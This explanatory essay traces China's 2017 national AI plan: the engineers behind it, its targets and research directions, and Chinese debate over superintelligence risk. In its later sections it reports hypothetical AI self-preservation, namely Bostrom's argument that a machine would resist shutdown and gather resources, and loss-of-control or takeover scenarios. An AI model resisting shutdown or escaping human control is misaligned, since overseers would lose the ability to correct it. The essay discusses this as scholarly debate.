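# China's 2017 national AI plan and the influence of expert discussion of AI risk

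## What the 2017 plan was and how China makes science policy

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 plan") is the Chinese government's national strategy for artificial intelligence. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan's goal is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it covers basic research, industry, public services, policing, defence, schooling and law. Within two weeks, specialists in Chinese technology policy had produced an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), for DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese policy documents on technology.

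The State Council opened the plan with its reasons for it. Other developed countries were treating AI as a source of economic strength and military security, and China had to compete. The economy needed new sources of growth. AI could improve care for an ageing population and help the authorities detect and prevent threats to social stability. The drafters acknowledged that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents but lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. They also included a paragraph on the harm AI might do, from lost jobs to breaches of privacy. It is hard to judge how much scientists, philosophers and policy scholars influenced that paragraph, and the provisions that follow from it, without knowing how such plans are produced.

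### Who decides

The Communist Party sets the direction and the government works out the details. In May 2016 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy* (2016), which sits above any single technology plan. A year later, Wang Zhigang, vice minister of science and technology, presented the AI plan as a major step in carrying out that strategy, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

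The State Council turns such directions into plans. *New plan gives innovation top priority* (China Daily, 2016) reported that Li Keqiang, then premier, chaired the executive meeting that approved the national science and technology plan in July 2016. Ministries do much of the drafting and most of the follow-up. For AI, the State Council gave overall coordination to a "leading small group" on science and technology reform. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes such groups as bodies through which President Xi Jinping exercises power. The practical work went to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was to house a new AI Plan Implementation Office.

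Creemers and colleagues describe that ministry as waning and say it used the rise of AI to stay relevant. They point out that the plan ties AI to virtually every other notable science programme. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, reads the plan as the ministry's attempt to take back high technology from other ministries and from the national academies of science and engineering. If that is right, some of the plan's contents reflect competition over who runs Chinese science more than views about AI.

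Xi's personal role is less clear. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) argues that Xi sets the direction of AI governance and acts as the final backstop, but does not manage the details the way he has with tutoring companies or Covid lockdowns. In Sheehan's model, policy passes through four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, companies and journalists argue, and the bureaucracy. Ideas move back and forth between these layers, and most of the work on AI rules has happened in the last two. In a companion paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan credits mid-level officials, academics, technologists and journalists with shaping those rules.

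This account is based on regulations from 2021 to 2023 on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. The 2017 plan came earlier and is a different kind of document, written mainly to promote an industry. Sheehan's model makes it plausible that experts influenced the plan, but does not establish that they did.

### What a State Council plan can command

In the cover notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council instructs provincial governments, ministries and other bodies under central control to implement the plan carefully. The plan therefore directs officials, and it affects companies and laboratories indirectly, through subsidies, contracts and later rules. The State Council scheduled laws and regulations on AI for later years, and the first major binding regulation on algorithms did not come until December 2021.

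The plan's orders are loose even for officials. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) compares the plan with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state companies largely built. AI depends on private firms, so the plan works as a "wish list". In English, its strategic objectives take up 530 words and its list of tasks takes up 6,704, covering items such as maritime robots, smart fisheries and parcel sorting. Local officials, whose promotion depends on standing out, look through the list for something they can deliver. One economic zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund for AI, and a branch of the Beijing police was a possible buyer for software that tracks people on camera. MacroPolo says Beijing directs work on AI chips and military uses more tightly.

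Ministries then add detail. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan with some measurable targets for 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as one of several documents that flesh out the State Council's text. The State Council's 2017 plan leaves much of the division of labour between ministries for later. An earlier State Council plan, from late 2016, was more exact and has an appendix naming the ministries responsible for each technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries*.

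Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. The plan cannot account for all of the increase, because it appeared only in the second half of 2017. Singer and Sheehan also stress that the state already had a large network of public venture funds, which it could now direct towards AI.

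Creemers and colleagues write that several phrases in the plan are there to placate officials in a bureaucracy that needs consensus, not to affect policy. A sentence about risk could be there for the same reason. But Creemers also warns against dismissing the plan as empty words, because officials spend real political capital on drafting a plan like this and considerable resources on carrying it out.

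### How experts reach decision makers

The most formal route is through the academies. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body of elected senior engineers, carries out consulting projects for the government. One of these, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China", led to a book by Pan Yunhe, a member of the academy. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) had already set out the case for a new stage of AI and made suggestions for China. Unlike someone who has a worry but no commission, members of a consulting project have a subject, an official audience and a reason to write recommendations that a ministry can use.

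Experts also take part in drafting. For the 2016 science plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology spent two years on the text and asked other departments for suggestions, according to *China aims to become innovation powerhouse by 2020*. In *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, Wu, Lu and Zhu (2020) describe themselves as experts from universities and industry who were involved in various stages of the AI plan. Their account confirms that specialists had access but doesn't identify who proposed which sentence.

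Standing committees are another channel. In the plan, the State Council ordered an advisory committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology announced on 15 November 2017. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* counts 27 members, most of them academics and researchers, with five from industry. The committee was announced four months after the plan, so it could not have shaped the plan's content, although its members may have influenced it individually. The committee could still influence how ministries carried out the plan.

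Experts also lecture to China's leaders. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, spoke on AI and its social impact to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) contains the text. Because a lecture presents an idea to powerful people under an expert's own name, the idea is unusually easy to trace, but this doesn't establish what the listeners did with it.

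Public argument can also influence policy, at least in the case of regulations. Sheehan traces the protections for delivery workers in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms to academics and journalists who had documented those workers' conditions. The links from an outside concern to a legal provision are fairly complete in this case, which makes it a useful standard for judging claims about the 2017 plan.

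### The plans that came before

Two national documents from 2016 show what Chinese AI policy looked like just before the 2017 plan. The government published the first in May as part of "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread internet technology through the economy. CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* gives the text in English. The document sets out an industrial programme of nine sets of projects, including smart homes, self-driving cars, drones, wearable devices and robots. Its goal was for China to have several world-leading AI companies and a market "measured at the 100-billion level" by 2018. Its safety measures cover cybersecurity, privacy standards and the management of drones. It has no section on ethics and does not discuss job losses.

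The State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation*, released in July 2016, covered the five years to 2020 and gave AI a modest place. It lists 15 new major projects for the period to 2030, including quantum computing, brain science, big data, and smart manufacturing and robotics, but not AI. AI appears in a short entry under information technology, where the aim is machines with humanlike vision, hearing, language and thinking, and again as a field in which officials might add a project later.

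The 2017 plan took up that option by creating a major AI science project, which the academy engineers had been pressing for in the meantime. The plan's drafters called the scheme "1 + N", where "1" was this project and "N" was AI work inside other national programmes. Within a year, AI had gone from a possible addition to having its own strategy.

### The targets

The State Council set three deadlines, each with figures for industry and aims for research.

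| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Research and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan | In step with advanced world levels; important progress in theory and core technologies |
| 2025 | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications leading the world |
| 2030 | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan | World-leading theory, technology and applications; major breakthroughs in areas such as brain-inspired and swarm intelligence |

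Swarm intelligence here means problem-solving by many people or machines working together. Laskai estimated the size of China's AI industry in 2017 at around 10 billion yuan, or 1.5 billion dollars. By that estimate, the industry had to grow fifteenfold in about three years to meet the 2020 target, and a hundredfold to meet the 2030 target. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as AI, and MacroPolo calls the totals "hand-wavy". MacroPolo also expected the wish-list method to suit the industrial targets better than the scientific ones, since subsidies can spread a technology that already works but cannot reliably produce a breakthrough.

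According to the East Asian Institute's *China's AI takes off* (2026), AI in China had moved from pilot projects to use across the economy by January 2026. The State Council's timetable includes ethical norms and laws, but all its numerical targets are for growth.

### Terms that the debate depends on

General AI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Chinese writers of the period often call this "strong AI", and some add that it must be conscious, which is a stricter definition. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

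One route from general AI to superintelligence is self-improvement. A system good enough at AI research improves its own design, the improved system does the same, and its owner gains a growing lead over every rival. An article from NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, connects this scenario with the plan's aim of a "first-mover advantage". This connection is the article's own interpretation, since the phrase appears in the plan's opening lines beside ordinary ambitions for science and national power, and the strategic objectives do not mention self-improving machines. Singer and Sheehan add that Chinese leaders of the time mostly understood AI through specific uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

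Near-term harms are those that people expect from AI already in use or close to it, such as lost jobs, breaches of privacy, and accidents with self-driving cars. Long-term risk is the danger from much more capable future systems, including loss of human control and human extinction. In the plan, "long-term" refers more narrowly to effects on social ethics.

Two Chinese words in the plan are hard to translate. *Anquan* means both safety, in the sense that a system causes no accidents or harm, and security, in the sense of protection against threats. DigiChina's translators wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one passage and "secure and controllable" in another. An English reader may think the first phrase is about engineering and the second about policing, although the Chinese adjective is the same. *Kekong*, "controllable", is equally ambiguous. It can mean that people keep control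 of a machine or that the state keeps control of its use. In the 2016 science plan, "independently controllable" computing technology means technology that does not leave China dependent on foreigners. Neither word alone is evidence that anyone was worried about superintelligence.

### What would count as influence

Concern about AI risk could have affected the plan in four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

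Expert discussion of AI risk could have changed the plan's wording. The best evidence would be a draft, or a drafter's testimony, showing that a passage came from a particular expert's advice. Similar phrasing is weaker evidence, because the plan and the expert's writing may both draw on older security policy or on foreign reports.

Expert discussion of AI risk could have changed the plan's priorities, such as which research received money or whether the State Council accepted slower growth in return for less danger. A plan can contain several paragraphs on risk and still have the same budget and deadlines it would have had without them.

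Influence on **institutions** would mean that an office or committee is responsible for risk and includes people who take that responsibility seriously. Influence on **enforcement** would mean that officials can make a developer test, change or withhold a system. Both kinds of influence can come after the text is finished. Judging influence on enforcement requires checking the motive as well as the rule, because a regulator may demand tests in order to control political content.

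For each of these, it also matters which risk was at stake and when leaders heard the advice. An expert who persuaded a ministry to prepare for unemployment influenced policy on AI risk, but that is not evidence that the ministry feared losing control of a superintelligence. Advice that leaders first heard in 2018 may have changed what ministries did next, but it cannot explain a sentence in the plan that the State Council had finished by 8 July 2017.

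## The engineers who proposed the plan and thought general AI remote

The experts most involved in the 2017 plan were senior engineers at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They asked China's leaders for a national AI programme, did much of the research behind the plan and helped to write it. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, led their work and set out its main ideas in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, which appeared in December 2016, seven months before the State Council completed the plan. He wanted China to move fast and thought it unlikely that machines would surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. He mentioned warnings about human extinction only in passing.

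### From the academy to the leadership

The engineers called the stage of AI they wanted China to pursue "AI 2.0". The academy approved a research project on it on 21 December 2015, almost three months before the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and held the opening meeting in Beijing on 22 March 2016. Five of the project's strands each covered one kind of technology, a sixth covered applications, and a seventh, led by Pan, combined the results.

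At a press briefing on 21 July 2017, the day after the plan's release, Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, said that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians had proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016 (State Council Information Office, 2017). Xu had been president of the academy and mayor of Shanghai. The central leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided on both a development plan and a major research project. The research project became the sixteenth on a list of national science projects that had not included AI.

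The Ministry of Science and Technology then commissioned the academy to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy for leading in AI by 2030, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). The academy held a meeting on 1 September 2016 to found an expert committee and discuss the planning. The engineers were therefore working towards the plan's 2030 deadline at least ten months before the public heard of it.

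Li Meng said that his own ministry, the academy, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body, drafted the plan. They worked with other departments under the direct leadership of Liu Yandong, a vice premier. Li Meng said that several hundred experts took part in the research and drafting, including members of the two national academies, university researchers and AI specialists from companies. Both the Politburo Standing Committee, which is the Party's top decision-making group, and a State Council executive meeting approved the plan.

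Liu's position probably gave the engineers more influence. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* describes Liu as having little background in technology and relying on the science agencies for detailed policy. This complicates Laskai's reading of the plan as the science ministry's attempt to take back control from the academies. The ministry gained the office that runs the plan, but it had depended on the academy for much of the content.

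Other scientists made similar requests. On 26 August 2016, after the leadership had received the academicians' proposal, Tan Tieniu, then vice president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, called for a plan covering the next decade or longer. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016) reports that he wanted China to build its own strength in core technology, high-end equipment and basic theory.

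### Gaps in the drafting record

Much of this history comes from one official, Li Meng, who was speaking at a launch and had reason to present the process as orderly and widely supported. He did not identify the several hundred experts or say what each contributed, and no draft with names attached is public. The public record therefore shows which institutions wrote the plan, but not who wrote its sentences on safety, law or ethics.

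There is also no record of whether any philosopher took part. Li Meng's "experts from universities" could include one, but the leadership of the academy's project makes a large role for philosophers unlikely. None of the seventeen people who led the strands or served as deputies was a philosopher. They were mostly computer scientists and engineers, with a few specialists from other fields for the strand on applications, including an infectious-disease doctor and an urban planner.

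The participants' own 2020 account, by Wu Fei, Lu Cewu, Zhu Mingjie and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, fills few of these gaps. *A Panorama of AI in China*, an alumni article from the University of Science and Technology of China, names Pan as the account's corresponding author. The other contributors came from leading universities and companies such as ByteDance and Meituan. An association of young AI scientists, directed by Shanghai's economic and information technology commission, organised the writing.

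Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI*, a news report on that account, dates the plan from 2015 to 2030, although the State Council issued it in 2017. The earlier year matches when the academy approved its own project, so the participants may have seen the project and the plan as one effort.

The article mainly surveys Chinese achievements and prospects. USTC reports that it lists ethical problems, along with a shortage of skilled people and an immature industry, as obstacles to the wide use of AI in China. To address the ethical problems, it proposes standardising AI ethics. At least in 2020, these participants saw ethics as one of the problems China had to solve so that AI could spread.

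### Pan's case for AI 2.0

Pan starts with three setbacks in AI. In 1973 James Lighthill reported to British funders that research on robots had no value and that progress elsewhere in the field was disappointing. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began work on a "fifth-generation" computer with 1,000 processing units, which its designers hoped would reason, listen and speak. After ten years and 850 million dollars, they had not solved the key problems. The third setback was Cyc, an American attempt that began in 1984 to write down all of human common sense by hand. Search engines and large collections of data overtook it in the 1990s.

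In his view, Lighthill judged AI while the field was still in its infancy. He concludes from the Japanese project that software and new ideas should lead, with hardware in support, and from Cyc that machines should gather knowledge from their surroundings automatically, because people cannot type it all in. More generally, he thinks AI failed whenever it did not suit the "information environment" of the time, meaning the available devices, networks and data, and what society wanted from them. He thinks this environment drives AI more than research does.

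The theory that AI had failed because of bad timing was useful to anyone advising a government, since officials could then judge from surrounding conditions when to invest. In 2016 China's conditions looked promising. Pan reports that more than 330 Chinese cities were building "intelligent city" systems, in a market worth over 80 billion yuan, and that sales of industrial robots rose 54 per cent in 2014. The theory is weaker as history, because common sense and open-ended reasoning may have been very hard problems, and Pan does not separate the effect of their difficulty from that of the projects' timing.

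Pan argues that four things had changed by 2016. Phones, sensors and networks had added a third space, cyberspace, to the physical world and human society. Demand for AI now came more from factories, hospitals and city governments than from academic curiosity. Data had become plentiful. The field's goal had also changed, from simulating human intelligence on a computer to what Pan wanted, which was systems that combine people with machines, crowds that solve problems over the internet, and larger systems such as a whole intelligent city.

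The change of goal matters most for how Pan saw risk, because his picture of AI includes no single artificial mind that might become humanity's rival. In a "hybrid-augmented" system, a person and a computer work together and achieve more than either could alone, as when a surgeon operates with a machine's help. Pan also said that most robots that copied animals had failed in use, and that the US military was turning from a four-legged "mechanical mule" back to unmanned combat vehicles. Drones and driverless cars, which copy no animal, had advanced quickly.

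Pan still wanted AI to become more general. His 2017 editorial, *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, defines the next generation of AI as more explainable, robust, open and general than the last. He seems to use "general" for methods that work across more tasks, since he thought a machine with the full range of human abilities was a long way off.

### Five research directions, from paper to plan

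Pan recommended five directions for Chinese research, each of which had its own strand in the academy's project. The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) lists all five in one sentence of its opening analysis as the new priorities of the field. Its Chinese wording is close to Pan's.

| Pan's direction | What he meant | Strand leader at the academy | Wording in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Turning large amounts of data into usable knowledge | Pan Yunhe | Knowledge learning driven by big data |
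| Internet crowd intelligence | Many people solving a problem together online | Li Wei | Integrated group intelligence |
| Cross-media intelligence | Understanding text, images, sound and video together | Gao Wen | Collaborative cross-media processing |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | People and machines working as one system | Zheng Nanning | Intelligence enhanced by human-machine collaboration |
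| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Unmanned vehicles, smart factories and similar machinery | Wu Cheng | Autonomous intelligent systems |

Some of these matches would be weak evidence alone, because big data and autonomous machines were common topics in 2016. "Cross-media" is stronger evidence because it came partly from Pan's own research group. Pan credits Chinese scientists with the concept of cross-media computing and cites a 2008 article that he wrote with Wu Fei, Zhuang Yueting and another colleague.

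English translations of the plan often use "swarm intelligence" for "crowd intelligence", which may make readers think of drones. Pan's examples of crowd intelligence were Wikipedia and EyeWire, an online game in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped trace the connections between nerve cells.

The State Council's sentence also follows the order in which Pan sums up the core ideas of AI 2.0: big data, cross-media, human-machine systems, crowds and autonomous systems. Li Meng used the same order when a journalist asked him at the briefing what was new about "new generation" AI. He added that such AI could read, manage and recombine human knowledge and make suggestions about production, daily life, resources and the environment. Pan had written nearly the same thing seven months earlier.

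The acknowledgements in Pan's paper also link it to the drafting. He thanks Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji, the academy's president, and says he could not have finished the work without them. He also thanks Li Wei, Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning and Wu Cheng, who led the other four technology strands, and Li Bohu, who led the strand on applications.

The paper probably did not persuade anyone in power. It came out five months after Xu's proposal and three months after the academy began planning the strategy for the ministry. By then the engineers had persuaded the government, and Pan was explaining their case to an international audience. The overlap between the paper and the plan is evidence that the same people worked on both.

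In addition to Pan's five directions, the plan's drafters called for breakthroughs in brain-inspired computing and in quantum computing for AI. According to Fudan University, the dean whom the academy invited in September 2016 ran an institute for brain-inspired intelligence. It is unknown whether he asked for brain-inspired computing to be added.

The five directions later guided spending. The Ministry of Science and Technology's call for 2020 funding applications, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, lists them as the main directions of the national AI research project. The ministry offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks that year. For some groups of tasks, applicants had to provide two yuan from other sources for each yuan from the state. The engineers thus influenced which research China funded as well as the plan's vocabulary. Pan went on to head the Strategic Advisory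 Committee that CSET profiled.

### What the engineers thought of the danger

The engineers' influence on the plan's approach to research is unusually easy to trace, but there is much less evidence to trace their influence on its approach to risk, because Pan wrote so little about risk.

In his introduction, Pan mentions that famous scientists had warned in newspapers that AI "could spell the end of the human race" and that computers would overtake people within 100 years. His references show that both warnings came from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in 2014 and 2015. He cites them after describing AlphaGo's victory, as signs of how much attention AI was attracting, and does not say there whether Hawking was right.

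He answers later, in the passage on hybrid systems, that machines may surpass people in specialised fields but are unlikely to do so in general intelligence "in the next 60 years". He cites no survey or study for the figure. The closest he comes to giving a reason is his next remark, that human intelligence is natural and biological and so differs from the artificial kind. The forecast looks far too slow in late 2026, when some forecasters expect such AI within years.

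Pan ends by suggesting that scientists and think tanks from different countries cooperate on the "appropriate development" of AI, because of its influence on human development. He does not name a danger for them to work on. None of his five directions is research on keeping AI safe, although he includes safety among the qualities that online crowd platforms need. He complains that deep-learning systems are hard to explain and generalise poorly, but he treats both as technical faults that new methods should fix. Many researchers now see the difficulty of explaining these systems as a safety problem.

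Other Chinese specialists were more openly dismissive. *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), a set of proposals for Chinese AI that followed the AlphaGo match, calls talk of the "singularity", superintelligence and human extinction sensational. It compares the excitement of 2016 with the enthusiasm for neural networks around 1986, though it accepts that computers and data had improved enormously since then.

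Zheng Nanning, who led the academy's strand on hybrid systems, expected AI to affect human development more than any other technology over the next 30 years. In *科技界声音* (2016), a column of quotations from scientists, he also recalled that AI had completely failed to reach its "grand goals" in the twentieth century and that a research "winter" had followed. An engineer who remembered that history would have found it natural to doubt forecasts of superintelligence.

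Officials knew about these forecasts. At the briefing, Li Meng divided AI into weak, strong and super stages. He said strong AI would come very close to human intelligence and would need a breakthrough in brain science. The general view internationally, he said, was that it would arrive around 2050. Super AI would come later. He placed the plan's "new generation" before both.

Li Meng's date for strong AI is about 25 years earlier than the end of Pan's 60-year period. The two forecasts are not quite comparable, since Li Meng meant machines that come close to human intelligence and Pan meant machines that surpass it. Both dates were decades after the plan's last deadline in 2030. The ministry included superintelligence in its account of AI's future, but placed it after the period it was planning for.

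The questions about risk at the briefing were about current issues. One journalist raised the dispute over a Baidu driverless car that had gone onto Beijing's Fifth Ring Road. Li Meng replied that AI's development was somewhat uncertain but that its effects on the economy and society were controllable overall. On jobs, he said that earlier machines had also put people out of work and that technology in the long run creates far more jobs than it destroys. He said laws and policies on ethics would follow further study. He did not mention people losing control of AI systems.

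### Why falling behind looked like the nearer danger

Pan and his colleagues make the points needed for a strong argument that progress should come before precaution, though Pan never makes that argument at length.

In 2016 the best AI systems did narrow tasks, and nobody could say what a general one would look like. If general AI depended on a breakthrough in brain science, safety research on it would have been guesswork about an unknown design. Scientists in the 2030s or 2040s would know far more and still have time to act. Researchers had promised humanlike machines before and failed to deliver them, which was another reason for patience.

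The harm from delay was much easier to see. The plan describes China's technical weaknesses, and Li Meng said the country also lacked top researchers, whom the world's technology giants were recruiting at any price. Pan expected AI to ease China's pressing problems with medicine, education, poverty and pollution.

Li Deyi, another academician, stressed the lost opportunity. In Zhejiang Online's December 2016 interview *未来的15年到20年,将是人工智能的时代*, he quotes Xi Jinping's remark that a technological revolution is an opportunity for those who seize it and a challenge for those who do not. One could add that a country with little AI research of its own would have little say in how others built the technology, including how safely.

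Pan's preference for hybrid systems fits the argument well. If engineers build machines to work with people, society can have many of AI's benefits while people stay involved in the decisions, which is a kind of safeguard. But Pan recommends such systems because they perform better.

The argument depends heavily on Pan's forecast, and his reason for it fits poorly with his own account of the history of robotics. He observes that engineers did better once they stopped copying animals. By the same logic, a machine might surpass human intelligence without working like a brain, so the difference between biological and artificial intelligence would be weak evidence about when that will happen.

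The belief that general AI is remote is also a poor reason to do nothing about its risks. Even if it were 60 years away, China could have paid a few researchers to study loss of control with almost no effect on its growth targets. The case for speed justifies spending most of the money on development, but it doesn't explain why the engineers proposed no research on the longer-term problem.

The engineers' expectations were also in tension. Li Deyi urged haste because he expected AI to develop far faster than people were predicting, while Pan was calm about extinction because he expected general intelligence to come slowly. Both could be right only if rapid progress in specialised AI did not carry over into general AI.

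## The philosophers and scientists who warned of superintelligence

Some Chinese philosophers and scientists thought that advanced AI might escape human control or replace humanity, and that people should put restraints in place before it existed. Engineers usually learn from accidents, such as by building a better bridge after one falls. But if a machine far more capable than its makers got out of control, people might be unable to correct the mistake, so the safeguards would have to work the first time. Someone who reasons this way can accept Pan Yunhe's 60-year forecast and still want to prepare now.

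The best-known Chinese warnings about superintelligence are essays by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua. Both appeared in 2018, too late to have shaped the 2017 plan. Similar warnings had reached China earlier, mostly from abroad.

### Warnings in China before July 2017

On 25 June 2014, Science and Technology Daily (2014) reported that Stephen Hawking had told an American television programme that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. This was the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which later took charge of the 2017 plan. The editors treated the warning as popular science. They ran it under a headline about where the "evolution" of robots had got stuck, on the same page as a report on new cave species.

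Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the fullest argument for the danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a highly intelligent machine could pursue a trivial or harmful one. He also argues that almost any goal would give a machine reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, because both help it achieve that goal. A Chinese translation came out in 2015.

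Many Chinese readers encountered the idea in a cruder form. In January 2015 Tim Urban, an American blogger, published a long essay on how AI could become superintelligent. By February a Chinese translation was spreading on the messaging service WeChat, billed as the "strongest" case that AI was reaching the singularity. Urban drew on Bostrom, but also on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that technological progress will keep accelerating until machines overtake people.

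A specialist responded in June in a magazine of the China Computer Federation. In *Singularity Theory*, William Yang Wang (2015), then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the singularity was science or junk. He complained of hand-drawn charts with no sources or real data. He traced the term "technological singularity" to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 had expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years. These are fair objections to Kurzweil's curves, but they don't apply to Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on a curve or a date. Because the idea that AI could be dangerous reached China together with the singularity, a reader could reject both at once. The proposals for Chinese AI that followed the AlphaGo match rejected both.

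Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, thought superintelligence was possible and mostly welcomed the prospect. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises his 2015 article on a "superbrain". Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building a machine that matched or surpassed the human brain, and expected people to know by 2025 whether it could be done. He hoped such a machine would be less narrow-minded than humans and that humanity could merge into its evolution. But he admitted that he might be too optimistic and that people might meet "angels or devils".

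Responding to an open letter on AI that Hawking and Elon Musk had signed, Huang predicted that machines would surpass people within about 15 to 30 years, according to Tse (2019) in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, a set of conference slides with translated statements by Chinese experts. Tse also cites an international survey of AI researchers in which the median Chinese forecast was 28 years. Pan led the academy's project, but his view that general AI was remote was therefore one of several among Chinese computer scientists.

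Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was more worried than Huang. In 2015 he said that the step from weak to strong AI might take decades but that the next step, to superintelligence, would be very fast. He thought that if people lost control of AI, they would begin to lose it at the strong stage and would have none left by the time of superintelligence.

Hawking repeated his warning to a Chinese audience in April 2017, about ten weeks before the State Council completed the plan. In a video speech to a technology conference in Beijing, he said that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity". He then answered eight questions from Chinese scientists, investors and members of the public. The science website The Intellectual (2017) published the video and text of the speech.

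On 18 July, ten days after the State Council had completed the plan, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017) printed a discussion in which Jiang and another humanities scholar, Yu Hai, argued with two scientists. The headline called for an ethical "brake" on AI alongside a sprint for original research. One of the scientists, Wei Hui, thought that people had badly underestimated the complexity of human intelligence. Yu was responding partly to the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told a Beijing audience on 6 July that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic humans. Yu said this could happen only if machines became conscious. He could not say whether that was technically possible, but he trusted people not to let their own creation destroy them.

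Officials who followed the news could easily have known about the danger in 2016. They would have heard about it mainly from three foreigners (a physicist, an entrepreneur and a blogger), while Chinese specialists told them that it was nonsense or, in Huang's case, that it might be good news.

Bostrom's vocabulary later appeared in work by the engineers. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021) recommends "motivation selection", Bostrom's term for shaping what a system wants rather than limiting what it can do. It also suggests assessing a system's capabilities, motives and behaviour separately. Huang is one of the paper's seven authors, and another is Gao Wen, who had led one of the technology strands in the academy's AI 2.0 project. So at least one of the engineers behind the plan was willing to treat loss of control as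 a research problem, though this was four years after the plan appeared. Logogram thinks the paper is confused in places. For instance, it uses "consciousness" both for the ability to learn efficiently and for the tendency to evade human control.

In March 2018, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reported that substantive discussion of AI safety was emerging in China, but that there was still no agreement on where AI would end up. Some leading figures in the field dismissed both regulation and philosophising.

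### Zhao Tingyang's near-term worries

Zhao is a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. English-speaking readers know his work on this subject largely through *The Bostrom of China?*, a newsletter in which Ding introduced a translation of Zhao's 2018 essay. A professor of political philosophy told Ding that Zhao was very influential in China. The comparison with Bostrom fits Zhao's view of the stakes better than it fits his remedies, because the most important of them is a new kind of world politics.

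Zhao begins with four near-term worries about AI. One is a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. One obvious difference is that the bystander makes a single choice in an emergency, whereas a carmaker has to decide in advance whom its cars will protect in thousands of future crashes. Customers may also refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice them to save others.

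On unemployment, Zhao argues that Marx failed to foresee high technology, a pointed remark in a country whose official doctrine is Marxist. Marx expected capitalists to keep depending on workers, and workers to gain power from that dependence. If machines can do the work, workers lose both their wages and their bargaining power.

Zhao also worries that AI will estrange people from one another, because someone who can get help, conversation and company from a machine has less reason to put up with other people. His remaining near-term worry is AI weapons, which could let a state fight with fewer of its soldiers at risk and so give it less reason to hold back.

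All four problems could arise without general AI. Zhao's concern about jobs overlaps with one the State Council had already put in the plan. He disagrees with the plan's drafters about what might come later.

### His conditions for surviving superintelligence

Zhao accepts that superintelligence may be some way off but wants people to prepare for it anyway. In the passage that Tse translates, Zhao warns that AI may bring "the irreversible end of humanity", or at least of human history. Ding lists three things that Zhao thinks people need for basic safety.

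If people had an almost unlimited supply of energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, they and a superintelligence would not have to compete for resources, which would remove one plausible cause of conflict. But whether the supply would be enough depends on how fast demand grows. The Earth absorbs sunlight at a rate of roughly 120,000 terawatts, some 6,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts that humanity uses. A machine economy that doubled its energy use every year would use up that margin in less than 13 years.

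A superintelligence might also want land, metals or computing equipment. Bostrom argued that it could come into conflict with people even if it had everything it needed, because they could switch it off. Abundance makes conflict less likely only if the machine wants limited resources and does not see human control as an obstacle.

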